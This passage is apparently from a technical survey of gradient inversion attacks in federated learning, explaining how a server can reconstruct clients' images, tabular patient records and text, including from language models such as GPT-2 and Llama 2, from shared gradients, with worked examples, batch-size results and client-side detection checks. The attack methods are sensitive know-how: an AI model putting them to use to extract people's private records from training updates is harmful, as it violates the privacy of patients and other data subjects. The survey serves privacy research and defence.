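Suppose the loss changes at the rate *c* as a neuron's total increases. A record *x* then contributes *cx* to the gradient of that neuron's weights, just as each patient contributed a multiple of their features in logistic regression. The neuron's gradient adds up these contributions over the batch. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, write the gradients of all the neurons together as a product. With the division by the batch size absorbed into *D*, it is

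*G* = *DX*.

Each row of *X* is one of the *b* records. Each row of *G* is one neuron's gradient, and the matching row of *D* lists that neuron's coefficients for the *b* records.

*D* is the query matrix here, and each column of *X*, such as the brightness of one pixel across the batch, is a list of secrets. If the server knew *D*, it could find every pixel by least squares. With a layer of 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 records, it would have 1,000 equations for each pixel's 100 unknown values. But the server doesn't know *D*, because each coefficient depends on the record's contents and label. This differs from Dinur and Nissim's setting, where the attacker knows the coefficients but the answers contain errors. In a neural network without added noise, the answers are almost exact.

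The weight gradient *G* gives the server too few equations to solve for *D* and *X*. With 1,000 neurons, 3,072 inputs and 100 records, *D* has 100,000 unknown entries and *X* has 307,200, for a total of 407,200. *G* contains about 3.07 million numbers, but they are far from independent because every row is a mixture of the same 100 records. It takes only 100 × (1,000 + 3,072 − 100) = 397,200 numbers to specify a matrix of this kind, which is 10,000 fewer than the number of unknowns.

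The shortfall is 100 × 100 because the server can't tell the records from mixtures of them. Let *Q* be any invertible 100 × 100 matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *Q*⁻¹, can undo. Then

*DX* = (*DQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*X*),

so the mixtures *Q*⁻¹*X*, with coefficients *DQ*, produce exactly the same gradient as the real records. For a batch of two photographs, their sum and their difference would explain the gradient just as well as the photographs themselves.

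The bias gradients help a little. A record contributes *c* to a neuron's bias gradient, so each bias gradient is the sum of a row of *D*. This rules out every mixture whose proportions don't add up to 1, including the sum and the difference of the two photographs, but not one of the photographs paired with the average of both. In the example with 100 records, the biases add 100 equations, which leaves 9,900 missing.

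The server also has the model, so it can compute the *D* that any proposed set of records and labels would produce. *D* therefore adds no unknowns. Apart from the labels, the only unknowns are the 307,200 entries of *X*, which are fewer than the independent equations. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) shows for one common type of network that the gradient almost certainly determines the whole batch if the batch is much smaller than the layer. But *D* depends on the records in a complicated way, so the server can't recover them just by solving linear equations.

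### When a neuron responds to one record

If the batch holds a single record *x*, no other records are mixed into the gradient, and one neuron with a non-zero bias gradient is enough to recover *x*. The neuron's bias gradient is a number *c* and its weight gradient is *cx*, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives *x*. For example, if the record is (2, 1) and *c* is 0.5, the client sends a weight gradient of (1, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the division returns (2, 1).

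In a larger batch, the division still works for any neuron that responds to only one record. Such neurons can exist because of the *ReLU*, a widely used rule that makes a neuron output its total if positive and zero otherwise. When a record makes the total negative, a tiny change in the neuron's weights doesn't affect the output, so the record's coefficient is zero. In a network that has just started training, about half of the entries of *D* are typically zero.

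Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, published in September, turn this into a way of recovering records that never have a neuron to themselves. Suppose a batch contains the records A = (2, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (3, 2), and three of the neurons have these gradients:

| Neuron | Responds to | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
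|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | (1.67, 1.67) |
| 3 | B and C | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | (5, 1) |

The first ratio is A. The other two are mixtures and match no record. But once the server has A and its label, it can use its copy of the model to calculate A's contribution to neuron 2, which is (0.4, 0.2) to the weights and 0.2 to the bias. Subtracting these leaves (0.1, 0.3) and 0.1, and their ratio, (1, 3), is B. Subtracting B's contribution from neuron 3 then gives C.

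The hospital's nightly lupus totals allowed a similar subtraction, but it exposed only one person. Here, each recovered record can make others recoverable. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi took the idea from Luby transform codes, which let a receiver rebuild a message from combinations of its pieces by solving the simplest combination first and removing the result from the rest.

Subtracting a mixture by mistake would spoil every later step, so the server runs each candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the resulting bias gradients with the ones it received. A real record with the right label fits exactly, whereas a mixture almost never fits with any label. The server thus learns the label and confirms the record without access to the true data. Josep Domingo-Ferrer's objection that an attacker cannot tell a correct record from a plausible one doesn't apply to this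 attack, at least when the gradients are exact.

### How far subtraction gets

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the method on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and random starting weights. A passive server recovered the following shares of the records from one gradient:

| Data | *b* = 64 | *b* = 128 | *b* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
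| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The headline recovery rate of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128 holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but the other six datasets in the study all fell below 94% at *b* = 128. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas training commonly uses 32-bit. At the lower precision, errors could build up from one subtraction to the next.

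Recovery drops sharply as batch size grows because each pass needs neurons that respond to just one of the remaining records. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes. It stopped at 61 records because no neuron responded to exactly one of the other 195. A record surrounded by similar ones is especially hard to recover, since no neuron can respond to it alone until the attack has removed some of its neighbours.

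The process can start because images all partly resemble the average image, so a neuron's responses to them are not independent. A neuron whose weights happen to oppose that average stays off for nearly all of the images and responds only to a few unusual ones. If each neuron instead responded to each record independently with probability one-half, the chance that a given neuron responded to exactly one record in a batch of 100 would be about 10⁻²⁸.

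The attack therefore tends to recover unusual records first. In the ImageNet tests, these were often images much darker than the rest of the batch. As with the 2010 census, a low average success rate can understate the risk to people with unusual records.

### Searching for columns full of zeros

SPEAR, the attack by Dimitrov and colleagues, looks at whole columns of *D* and doesn't need any neuron that responds to only one record. Each column lists one record's coefficients across all the neurons, and about half of those coefficients are zero. Different records have their zeros in different places, so a mixture of several columns has hardly any. The server can therefore resolve the ambiguity by requiring columns with many zeros, because the true columns are almost certainly the only ones that qualify.

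The server can easily split *G* into two factors of the right shape, but they will almost certainly be mixtures of the true ones. To find a column of *D*, SPEAR picks *b* − 1 neurons at random and assumes that some record activates none of them. Normally, only one combination of the columns in the server's version of *D*, up to scale, is zero at all of those neurons. If it is also zero at about half of the other neurons, the assumption was right and the combination is a column of *D*. The bias gradient then fixes the scale of each column. Once the server has all *b* columns, it can recover the records by linear algebra.

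Most guesses are wrong. Any one record has a 1/2^(*b*−1) chance of leaving a given set of *b* − 1 neurons off, so the chance that at least one of the *b* records does so is about *b*/2^(*b*−1). By Dimitrov and colleagues' formula, finding all the columns takes about 180,000 guesses on average for a batch of 16 and about 3 × 10³⁰ for a batch of 100.

At moderate batch sizes, the method is nonetheless fast and exact. With batches of 20 images and 200 neurons per layer, it recovered 99% of the batches on each of four image datasets, in under three minutes per batch. It worked even on ImageNet photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, because larger records don't require more guesses. It also recovered every categorical entry in batches of 16 from Adult, a table of personal data. Unlike many earlier attacks, it needed neither the labels nor assumptions about what images or tables usually look like.

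At a batch size of 24, the success rate with 200 neurons fell to 63%, because more batches needed more than the two billion guesses the researchers allowed. With 2,000 neurons, the attack needed about 20 times fewer guesses and recovered every batch they tried, at sizes up to about 25 records.

SPEAR can recover larger batches when it starts with better guesses. Dimitrov and colleagues first used an older attack to produce rough images, then used those images to estimate which neurons each record leaves off. With these estimates, SPEAR recovered all ten test batches of 50 and six of ten batches of 100. In the four failures, it still found more than 97 of the 100 columns. A server with a rough idea of the images can therefore avoid much of the exponential guessing that a blind search requires.

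*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) does not use the rough images. Its method starts from a random combination of columns and gradually adjusts it to minimise the sum of the absolute values of its entries, while keeping the combination's overall size fixed. Minimising this sum favours lists with many exact zeros, which is also why the 2007 attack on databases could ignore a minority of wildly wrong answers. Repeating the process from up to a million starting points yields the different columns of *D*.

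With this method, the feasible batch size depends heavily on the number of neurons. The following results are for CIFAR-10 images, with 100 batches in each test:

| Neurons per layer | Share of batches recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% at *b* = 20, 25% at *b* = 30 |
| 1,000 | 100% at *b* = 65, 41% at *b* = 100, none at *b* = 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% at *b* = 150, 7% at *b* = 210 |

A different way of making the adjustments raised the last figure from 7% to 77%. More neurons make each column longer, which makes a true column's zeros stand out more clearly. Bakarsky and colleagues estimate that the largest recoverable batch grows slightly more slowly than the number of neurons.

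These are percentages of whole batches recovered, whereas Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report percentages of individual records, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A method that recovers 66.6% of the records from batches of 128 may rarely recover a complete batch.

### Are large batches computationally hard to invert?

Li and colleagues argue that they are. For their analysis, they simplify *D* to a table of 0s and 1s, so that each neuron releases a plain sum of the records it responds to. The server receives these sums and must work out both which records went into each one and what the records contain. Cryptographers call this the *hidden subset sum problem* and solve it by treating the data as a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and searching for unusually short vectors in it.

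Li and colleagues applied three such methods to image and shopping data. They recovered 500 records from each of three datasets, in batches of 10, without error. They also recovered a batch of 40 photographs all labeled "cat". Earlier attacks often failed when records in a batch shared a label, because the reconstructed images were too similar.

The attack's running time rose steeply with the batch size *b*, and Li and colleagues estimate that it grows as *b*⁹. At that rate, doubling the batch would make the attack 512 times slower, and attacking a batch of 128 would take about nine billion times as long as attacking a batch of 10. They conclude that this is why attacks do worse on large batches. They also expect secure aggregation over *N* clients to multiply the time by *N*⁹.

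However, *b*⁹ is the running time of only one kind of algorithm. It comes from the search for short vectors when the server uses twice as many neurons as there are records. With *b*² neurons, the same search would take on the order of *b*¹⁶ steps. Li and colleagues don't prove that a faster attack is impossible.

They also point to the ordinary subset sum problem, in which the numbers are known and only the chosen group is hidden. That problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. But a batch of photographs need not be one of the worst cases. Finding columns with many zeros is also intractable in the worst case, yet Bakarsky and colleagues did it routinely for batches of 150, and they report a running time that grows polynomially with the batch size.

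The simplified problem also leaves out the bias gradients, which Li and colleagues list as a topic for future work, and the server's ability to test a guess by running it through the model. Li and colleagues expect that realistic coefficients, which can take many values, would make the problem harder still. But the subtraction method works with the real coefficients, and it uses both the bias gradients and the ability to test guesses.

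Subtraction's running time also grows much more slowly than *b*⁹. Each pass begins with one division per weight, about three million for 1,000 neurons and small colour images, whatever the batch size. The time taken by the checks that follow depends mainly on the number of neurons and labels. Every pass but the last recovers at least one record, so there are at most *b* + 1 passes. For a given network, the running time therefore grows at worst roughly in proportion to the batch size. When the attack fails on a batch of 256, there are no neurons left that respond to only one record, so more computing time would not help.

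A more basic limit is the size of the gradient. The first layer's weight gradient has one row per neuron, and each row is as long as a record, so a batch with more records than the layer has neurons contains more unknown numbers than the gradient has entries. This limit isn't absolute, because later layers release further numbers and pixels can take only a limited set of values. Still, it is a firmer reason than *b*⁹ to expect very large batches to be safer, and the passive attacks stop working at much smaller batch sizes.

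### Text and the list of possible words

For text, a server can resolve the ambiguity without any zeros, because it has a complete list of the possible inputs. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of *d* numbers called its *embedding*. The server has the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, so it only has to determine which ones the client used.

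*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) applies this to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. In a transformer's first attention layer, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, the gradient is again a product of two unknown factors, with one row of *X* for each token. All mixtures of the tokens' embeddings lie in one flat region of space, which the server can normally recover exactly from the gradient. It can then test each token in the vocabulary by checking whether its embedding lies in that region.

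Suppose, for example, that each embedding had only three numbers and the client used two tokens. The mixtures of the two embeddings would form a plane, and any other token's embedding would almost certainly lie off it. With three tokens, the mixtures would fill the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary would pass the test. The test therefore works only if the batch contains fewer than *d* tokens in total.

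The first layer shows which tokens the client used, and the second layer helps put them in order. In models that generate text, a token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. The server can therefore rebuild each sentence from the beginning by trying every candidate for the next token and keeping those that pass the same test in the second layer. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first-layer test cut GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second-layer test left only the 32 correct ones.

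GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so at about 12 tokens per sentence, its limit would be around 63 sentences. The attack was close to perfect for batches of 32 sentences. With 64, it recovered all the words in the easiest dataset but only 2.8% in the hardest. Llama 2 7B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, and the attack recovered at least 98% of the words in all three datasets even with 128 sentences. A larger model can therefore leak more text from a single gradient, just as a wider layer exposes more images.

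The attack does less well on models such as BERT, in which every token's representation depends on the whole sentence. The server has to test complete sentences instead of building them one token at a time, and there may be far too many to test. Recovery was close to perfect for batches of one or two but fell to between 37% and 74% of the words for batches of eight, depending on the dataset.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a gradual one. It adjusts made-up embeddings until they lie as close as possible to the regions revealed by up to 15 layers, then picks the nearest real token for each. On a BERT-type model, it recovered about 60% of the words in batches of up to 16 sequences. It is less sensitive to rounding, because a small error no longer makes a correct token fail the test. However, it assumes that the server knows how many sequences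 there are and how long each one is.

### Networks without exact zeros

Photographs don't come from a fixed list, and some networks produce no exact zeros. *LeakyReLU*, for example, passes on a small fraction of a negative total instead of zero, so almost every neuron responds to every record. SPEAR then has no zeros to look for, and the subtraction method has no starting point.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, November 2026) uses the ratio of a neuron's weight gradient to its bias gradient. For a mixed neuron, this ratio is a combination of records whose proportions add up to 1, though some may be negative. With two records, every such ratio lies on the straight line through them. In the example with A, B and C, neuron 2's ratio of (1.67, 1.67) lies a third of the way along the line from A to B. Three records define a plane, and 100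 records define a flat 99-dimensional region.

With enough such ratios, the server can compute this region, called an *affine subspace*, and describe each unknown image with 99 numbers instead of 3,072. This doesn't determine where in the region the real images lie. To narrow that down, Bouros and Liavas adjust a set of candidate images until their gradient resembles the real one, while keeping them in or near the region.

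This produces approximate images, which Bouros and Liavas rate with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images. For CIFAR-10 batches of 64 in a LeakyReLU network, their best version scored 0.139, compared with 0.305 for the better of two earlier attacks. The advantage shrank at a batch size of 128 and disappeared at 256. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of slightly larger photographs, the score for batches of 128 was 0.092, compared with 0.274. Each figure is an average over only five batches.

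In a ReLU network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few for the method to locate that layer's region. On this network, one of the earlier attacks produced better images than the method did for all batches of 32 or more.

The server doesn't need to know the batch size in advance. Without noise, it can usually get the size from the gradient by counting the independent rows in *G*. Overestimating the size can improve the result, because the search often finds one image twice and misses another. When Bouros and Liavas looked for 32 images in a CIFAR-10 batch of 16, the score of one version improved from 0.161 to 0.034.

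That score covers only the 16 best reconstructions, which the researchers chose by comparing them with the true images. A real server would have to pick them out without the true images. Bouros and Liavas consider this easy for images, since bad reconstructions are usually duplicates or noise. But a clear image can still differ from the original in detail, and the server has no exact check like the one in the subtraction method. Domingo-Ferrer's objection is therefore stronger against approximate reconstructions than against exact ones.

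## Do large batches protect clients in realistic training?

Most published attacks on gradients use *gradient matching*, a search for records whose gradient resembles the one the client sent, rather than solving for the records exactly. Large batches weaken this search, and in deep networks trained on large photographs it often fails even for a single image. But large batches protect clients much less in some simpler networks, in language models, and when the server alters the model.

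### Searching for a batch that fits

Gradient matching on images repeats a short cycle:

1. The server starts with a guess, such as *b* images of random noise.
2. It uses its copy of the model to compute the gradient that the guess would produce.
3. It measures the mismatch between this gradient and the real one.
4. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, then returns to step 2.

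In symbols, the server looks for the batch *X* that minimises

*d*(*g*(*X*), *g*₀) + *λR*(*X*),

where *g*(*X*) is the gradient of the guess, *g*₀ is the gradient the server received, and *d* measures the mismatch. *R* is a penalty for implausible records, and *λ* sets its weight.

Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and demonstrated it on small networks. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a penalty for images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply. These changes let them attack deeper networks and larger images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues observe in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that later attacks still use essentially the same search.

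*ARES* (Gong, Zhang et al., 2026) puts the usual limit for passive attacks of this kind at batches of fewer than 64. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu et al., 2026) notes that even with information from several rounds, the results get much worse for ImageNet photographs once the batch exceeds 256.

### Why different batches can fit almost equally well

*Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) gives the extreme example of a linear model whose gradient reveals only the sum of the records. If two patients' ages add up to 90, they could be 40 and 50 or 20 and 70, and an attacker cannot tell which from the gradient. Most gradients contain far more information than a sum, but very different batches can still have nearly the same gradient. A query matrix with a very small singular value causes the same difficulty.

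The length of the gradient also limits matching attacks, as it does exact attacks. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.7 million parameters, so a batch of 78 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels has more unknowns than the gradient has entries, though matching usually fails on much smaller batches.

Records with the same label are especially hard to separate. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, attacked batches of four small photographs and scored the reconstructions with SSIM, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images. The score was 0.74 when all four labels differed and 0.41 when all four were the same. In the same-label batch, the gradient of a single image had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch (1 would mean the same direction), so one image could account for the batch's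 gradient nearly as well as all four. Guo and colleagues' reconstructions were also worse on well-trained models, where different images have more similar gradients than in untrained ones.

The theory is less conclusive. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of values per image. Their proof assumes that the gradient mismatch has a single lowest point, but two images with the same label can swap places without changing the gradient, so there are at least two. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse a different attack on two-layer networks. Their upper bound on the error doubles when the batch size doubles, but using four times as many neurons in the layer cancels the increase. An upper bound on the error doesn't rule out accurate reconstruction, so neither result proves that a large batch protects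 its records.

### What priors add

A *prior* is whatever the attacker assumes about the records before seeing the gradient. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that priors make the search less ambiguous. The census attack used the prior that counts are whole numbers and never negative. For photographs, the prior may be that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and for text, it may be a language model's estimate of which sentences are likely.

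A stronger image prior is a *generator*, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. The server searches only among pictures the generator can make. The results look convincing, but the details may come from the generator rather than the client's gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise, one attack still produced pictures of the right kind of object because it knew the label. When they used a generator trained on ImageNet to attack images from CIFAR-100, a different collection, the results did not even show objects like those in the originals.

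*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) combines matching with a generator to attack clients that fine-tune a large image model by training only a small set of added parameters. It shows reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16, as well as faces of 128 × 128 pixels. Guo and colleagues had also recovered small images from this kind of fine-tuning, but their attack did poorly on ImageNet photographs. Josep Domingo-Ferrer's objection that a plausible image need not be a real one applies fully to attacks that depend on a generator.

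### Deep networks under easy conditions

Valadi and colleagues make the strongest case that matching is not a practical threat to modern image systems. They did the study in response to a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that an attacker might be able to extract patient information from the model weights, and the project did not continue past the pilot.

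The researchers made the attacker's task easy. The client always took one training step, and each batch held one image, except in the ResNet-18 tests, which used 16, and one later test, which used two. The server had the label, and the researchers chose images that seemed vulnerable. They also tried many attack settings, so poor tuning was unlikely to explain a failure.

They tested two modes of *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network. Training mode uses the average and spread of the current batch, while inference mode uses fixed figures from earlier training. Clients normally train in training mode, although some systems keep the figures fixed.

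| Network | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | 16 small photographs | Recognisable in training mode |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | 16 small photographs | Unrecognisable in training mode; recognisable in inference mode |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | One photograph | Nothing recognisable in training mode; faint shapes in inference mode |
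| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | One photograph | Nothing recognisable in either mode |
| Swin-T | One photograph, 224 × 224 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | Two photographs, 224 × 224 | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T | One photograph, 224 × 224 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 | One photograph, 224 × 224 | Almost entirely noise |

The two ResNet-18 networks have the same depth and width, so the order of a few operations determined whether the attack worked. Image size and the first layers matter too. When the researchers adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to 32 × 32-pixel images, they reconstructed the test image accurately from both.

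For the ResNet-18 tests, they also improved on earlier attacks by using the running averages that batch normalisation keeps. Clients often share these, and each new running average is typically nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the current batch's average. The server can therefore calculate the batch's average from two successive running averages. If the running average moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.

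To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues took points on a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point, they compared a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. For YOLOv8-nano in training mode, at least one random step reduced the mismatch more than the step towards the true image in 97% of comparisons, so a search that starts from noise has almost nothing to guide it. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on small images, this happened in only 9% and 1% of comparisons, but the attack still failed. The researchers suspect that many images fit these gradients about equally well, even with a batch size of one.

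They argue that the search has barely changed in seven years and that progress has come mainly from easier conditions, such as small images, simple networks, inference mode, altered models and stronger priors. More computing power cannot recover information that a gradient does not contain, so they expect no large advance unless someone finds a new way for gradients to leak information.

The experiments strongly suggest that this kind of search fails on these networks, but not that the gradients lack the information, since a gradient can determine a batch that a particular search never finds. Each setting used only one target, and the researchers judged success partly by eye. In the ResNet-18 tests, a recognisable reconstruction had an SSIM of 0.054 and an unrecognisable one had 0.041. Valadi and colleagues excluded learned priors, but they cite earlier work that used one to reconstruct 224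 × 224 photographs from a vision transformer. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, much like the setups they found vulnerable.

### Why exact attacks reach larger batches

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi conclude the opposite, that researchers have underestimated the leakage. Their passive attack subtracts each recovered record from the gradient, and it recovered most of the photographs in ImageNet batches of 128. The two studies hardly conflict, however, because they cover different networks and attacks.

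The subtraction attack needs a *fully connected* first layer, in which every neuron receives the whole record. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and have a fully connected layer only near the end. Gong and colleagues explain that dividing the gradients of that later layer gives the values that entered it, and the attacker must still reconstruct the image from those values. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work.

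They also tested networks with random starting weights, although their abstract refers to an "honestly trained network". The results therefore apply most directly to the first round. Guo and colleagues found that training weakens gradient matching, but it could affect the subtraction attack differently, because that attack depends on which neurons respond to which records.

Valadi and colleagues' forecast for gradient matching does not apply to exact attacks, because these also use structure that matching does not use, such as neurons that respond to only one record.

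The difference matters for the Swedish project, which used tables of patient data instead of photographs. Models for such tables often begin with a fully connected layer, so Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's experiments may be a better guide to the project's risk than tests on deep image networks. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of data.

Language models are another exception, even though they are deep and modern. An exact attack on Llama 2 recovered nearly all the words from 128 sentences at once. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) examines text recovery from clinical documents at batch sizes of up to 256. Larger batches lowered the average quality of the reconstructions, but some rounds with batches of 256 leaked about as much as rounds with batches of 64, so the average can understate how much the worst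 rounds expose patients.

### When the server sees only the net change

Everything so far assumes that the server can obtain the gradient of a single step. A client that takes one plain step changes the model by the gradient times a fixed *learning rate*, with the sign reversed, so the server can recover the gradient by dividing the change by the negative of the learning rate. In an experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the gradient recovered this way matched the one the client computed. This no longer works when the client takes several steps, or when each step also depends on earlier gradients.

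The model that predicts a patient's score as *w* times a measurement shows why. At *w* = 0.5, the two patients' gradients were 3 and −4, which add up to −1. Suppose the client instead trains on one patient at a time with a learning rate of 0.05:

| Order | *w* after one step | Second gradient | Final *w* | Total inferred by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, then second | 0.35 | −5.2 | 0.61 | −2.2 |
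| Second patient, then first | 0.70 | 6.6 | 0.37 | 2.6 |

The same two records move *w* in opposite directions depending on their order, and neither total is close to −1. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes how several local steps make it harder to separate one record's contribution from the rest.

The effect depends on how much the model changes. With a learning rate of 0.001, training on the first patient and then the second gives a total of −1.02, almost the true sum. When Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse two local steps, they assume that the first step barely changes the model, and find that their upper bound on the attack's error grows in the same way as before.

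A server can also imitate the client's training by running the same number of steps on its guessed images and comparing the resulting change in the model with the real one. Guo and colleagues tried this on small photographs, with local batches of 16 and five passes through the client's data. The reconstructed images had an SSIM of 0.53 when the server knew the training settings, 0.35 when it used the wrong settings, and 0.13 when it treated the whole change as one gradient.

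They conclude that FedAvg itself resists matching, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. The server usually knows the settings and often chooses them. When it knew them in this test, extra passes added no visible protection. The similarity was 0.51 after one pass and no lower after five, though the reconstructions were still far from perfect.

Smaller local batches helped protect clients against a server that knew the settings. After five passes, the reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.35 with a batch size of 1, compared with 0.53 with a batch size of 16. This is probably because smaller batches divide the same data into more steps, and the server never sees the models between those steps. Under FedAvg, a larger local batch can therefore make matching easier.

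### A server that chooses its queries

Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses the queries, whereas a passive server is limited to the queries the current model produces. An active server chooses the queries by setting the model's parameters, which determine how much each record contributes to each number in the gradient.

The server does not know who is in the batch or what their records contain, so it cannot select people by name. It can still choose parameters that treat records differently according to their contents. Cohen and Nissim similarly used arithmetic on customer numbers to select irregular groups in Diffix. Diana and colleagues call their chosen parameters queries and adjust them from round to round based on earlier answers.

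Active attacks succeed on much larger batches. Diana and colleagues report that their previous attack recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet photographs from one batch in ten rounds. Their new attack also certifies which reconstructions are correct, including rows of tabular data, which can't be checked by eye. The active version of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack needs only one round. It recovered 98% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of 300 and, with the help of similar data, every record in batches of 512 from a smartphone motion dataset.

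Many earlier active attacks added an unusual layer to the model, which clients could easily notice. Gong and colleagues designed their attack to leave the architecture unchanged and to also work on convolutional networks.

Clients may still notice altered parameters. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tested four attacks that were supposed to be hard to detect. Its checks, which a client can run before sending anything, look for improbable patterns in the weights and sudden changes in how the model behaves on the client's own data. The checks detected every attack in all 22 configurations, with batches of 64 or 100.

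The false alarm rate was below 1% in 19 configurations but 7%, 24% and 34% in the other three. At the highest rate, a client would refuse about a third of the honest models it received. More cautious thresholds reduced the two highest rates to about 4% and still caught nearly all the attacks.

These results do not cover the newer attacks on batches of several hundred, or a server that designs its attack to pass these checks. Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not check the model. Detection also protects only clients that run the checks, and it cannot catch a passive attack, which does not alter the model.

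### The largest batches so far

The results below come from different datasets and measures of success, so the batch sizes are not a ranking of the attacks.

| Setting | Largest batch | What the attacker recovered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive matching, modern image network (Valadi and colleagues) | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours of a large photograph | Swin-T; known label; one local step; no learned prior |
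| Passive matching, older image network (Valadi and colleagues) | 16 | Recognisable small photographs | ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution; known labels |
| Passive matching after several local steps (Guo and colleagues) | 16 per step | Approximate small photographs | Known labels and training settings |
| Passive subtraction (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | 128 | 94.7% of ImageNet photographs, exactly | Fully connected first layer; random starting weights |
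| Passive search for zeros (Bakarsky and colleagues) | 210 | 77% of batches of small photographs, exactly | 4,000 neurons per layer; many exact zeros |
| Passive test of possible words (Petrov and colleagues) | 128 sentences | At least 98% of the words | Llama 2; one exact gradient |
| Active server, one round (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | 512 | Every record of motion data, exactly | Fully connected first layer; similar data; no client checks |
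| Active server, ten rounds (Diana and colleagues) | 1,024 | Up to 1,024 ImageNet photographs, exactly | Repeated access to the same client; no client checks |

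## Do more rounds reveal more?

This section assumes that the server sees the client's own updates, not just a sum over many clients. A hospital that trains a model with 6 million parameters for 3,000 rounds sends the server 18 billion numbers, but a number adds no information if the server could have calculated it from earlier rounds. Updates can stop revealing new information after a few rounds in linear regression, but they can keep revealing it in neural networks, where some attacks use it to recover batches that one round would barely expose.

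### When linear regression runs out of new equations

Suppose a client trains a linear regression on the same full batch in every round, and the server knows neither the features nor the labels. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient is

*X*ᵀ*Xθ* − *X*ᵀ*s*,

where *X* again holds the features, *s* the labels and *θ* the weights. The records affect the gradient only through two sets of sums. *X*ᵀ*X* has an entry for each pair of features, such as the total over all patients of age times blood pressure. *X*ᵀ*s* has an entry for each feature, the total of that feature times the label. Only *θ* changes between rounds, so the server can find both sets of sums:

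1. It subtracts the first round's gradient from each later one. This removes *X*ᵀ*s* and leaves *X*ᵀ*X* times the change in the weights.
2. With *d* features, *d* changes in independent directions determine *X*ᵀ*X*.
3. It multiplies *X*ᵀ*X* by the first round's weights and subtracts the first gradient, which leaves *X*ᵀ*s*.

This takes *d* + 1 rounds. The server can then calculate the client's gradient for any weights, so later updates help only by averaging out any noise.

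The model that predicts a patient's score as *w* times a measurement has one parameter, so two rounds are enough to recover the formula for its gradient. Its two patients had measurements of 3 and 2 and scores of 1 and 2, so their average gradient is 13*w* − 7, where 13 is 3² + 2² and 7 is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2. The client sends −0.5 when *w* is 0.5 and 0.8 when *w* is 0.6. The gradient rises by 1.3 when *w* rises by 0.1, so the slope is 13, and substituting either point gives the 7. Every later gradient lies on the same line, so further rounds reveal nothing more about the two patients.

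If a hospital has 1,000 patients and records 20 features for each, the server receives 420 numbers in the first 21 rounds. Only 230 are independent, because the entry for age and blood pressure in *X*ᵀ*X* is the same as the one for blood pressure and age. Even after 3,000 rounds, the server still has only 230 equations for the 21,000 unknown values in the records.

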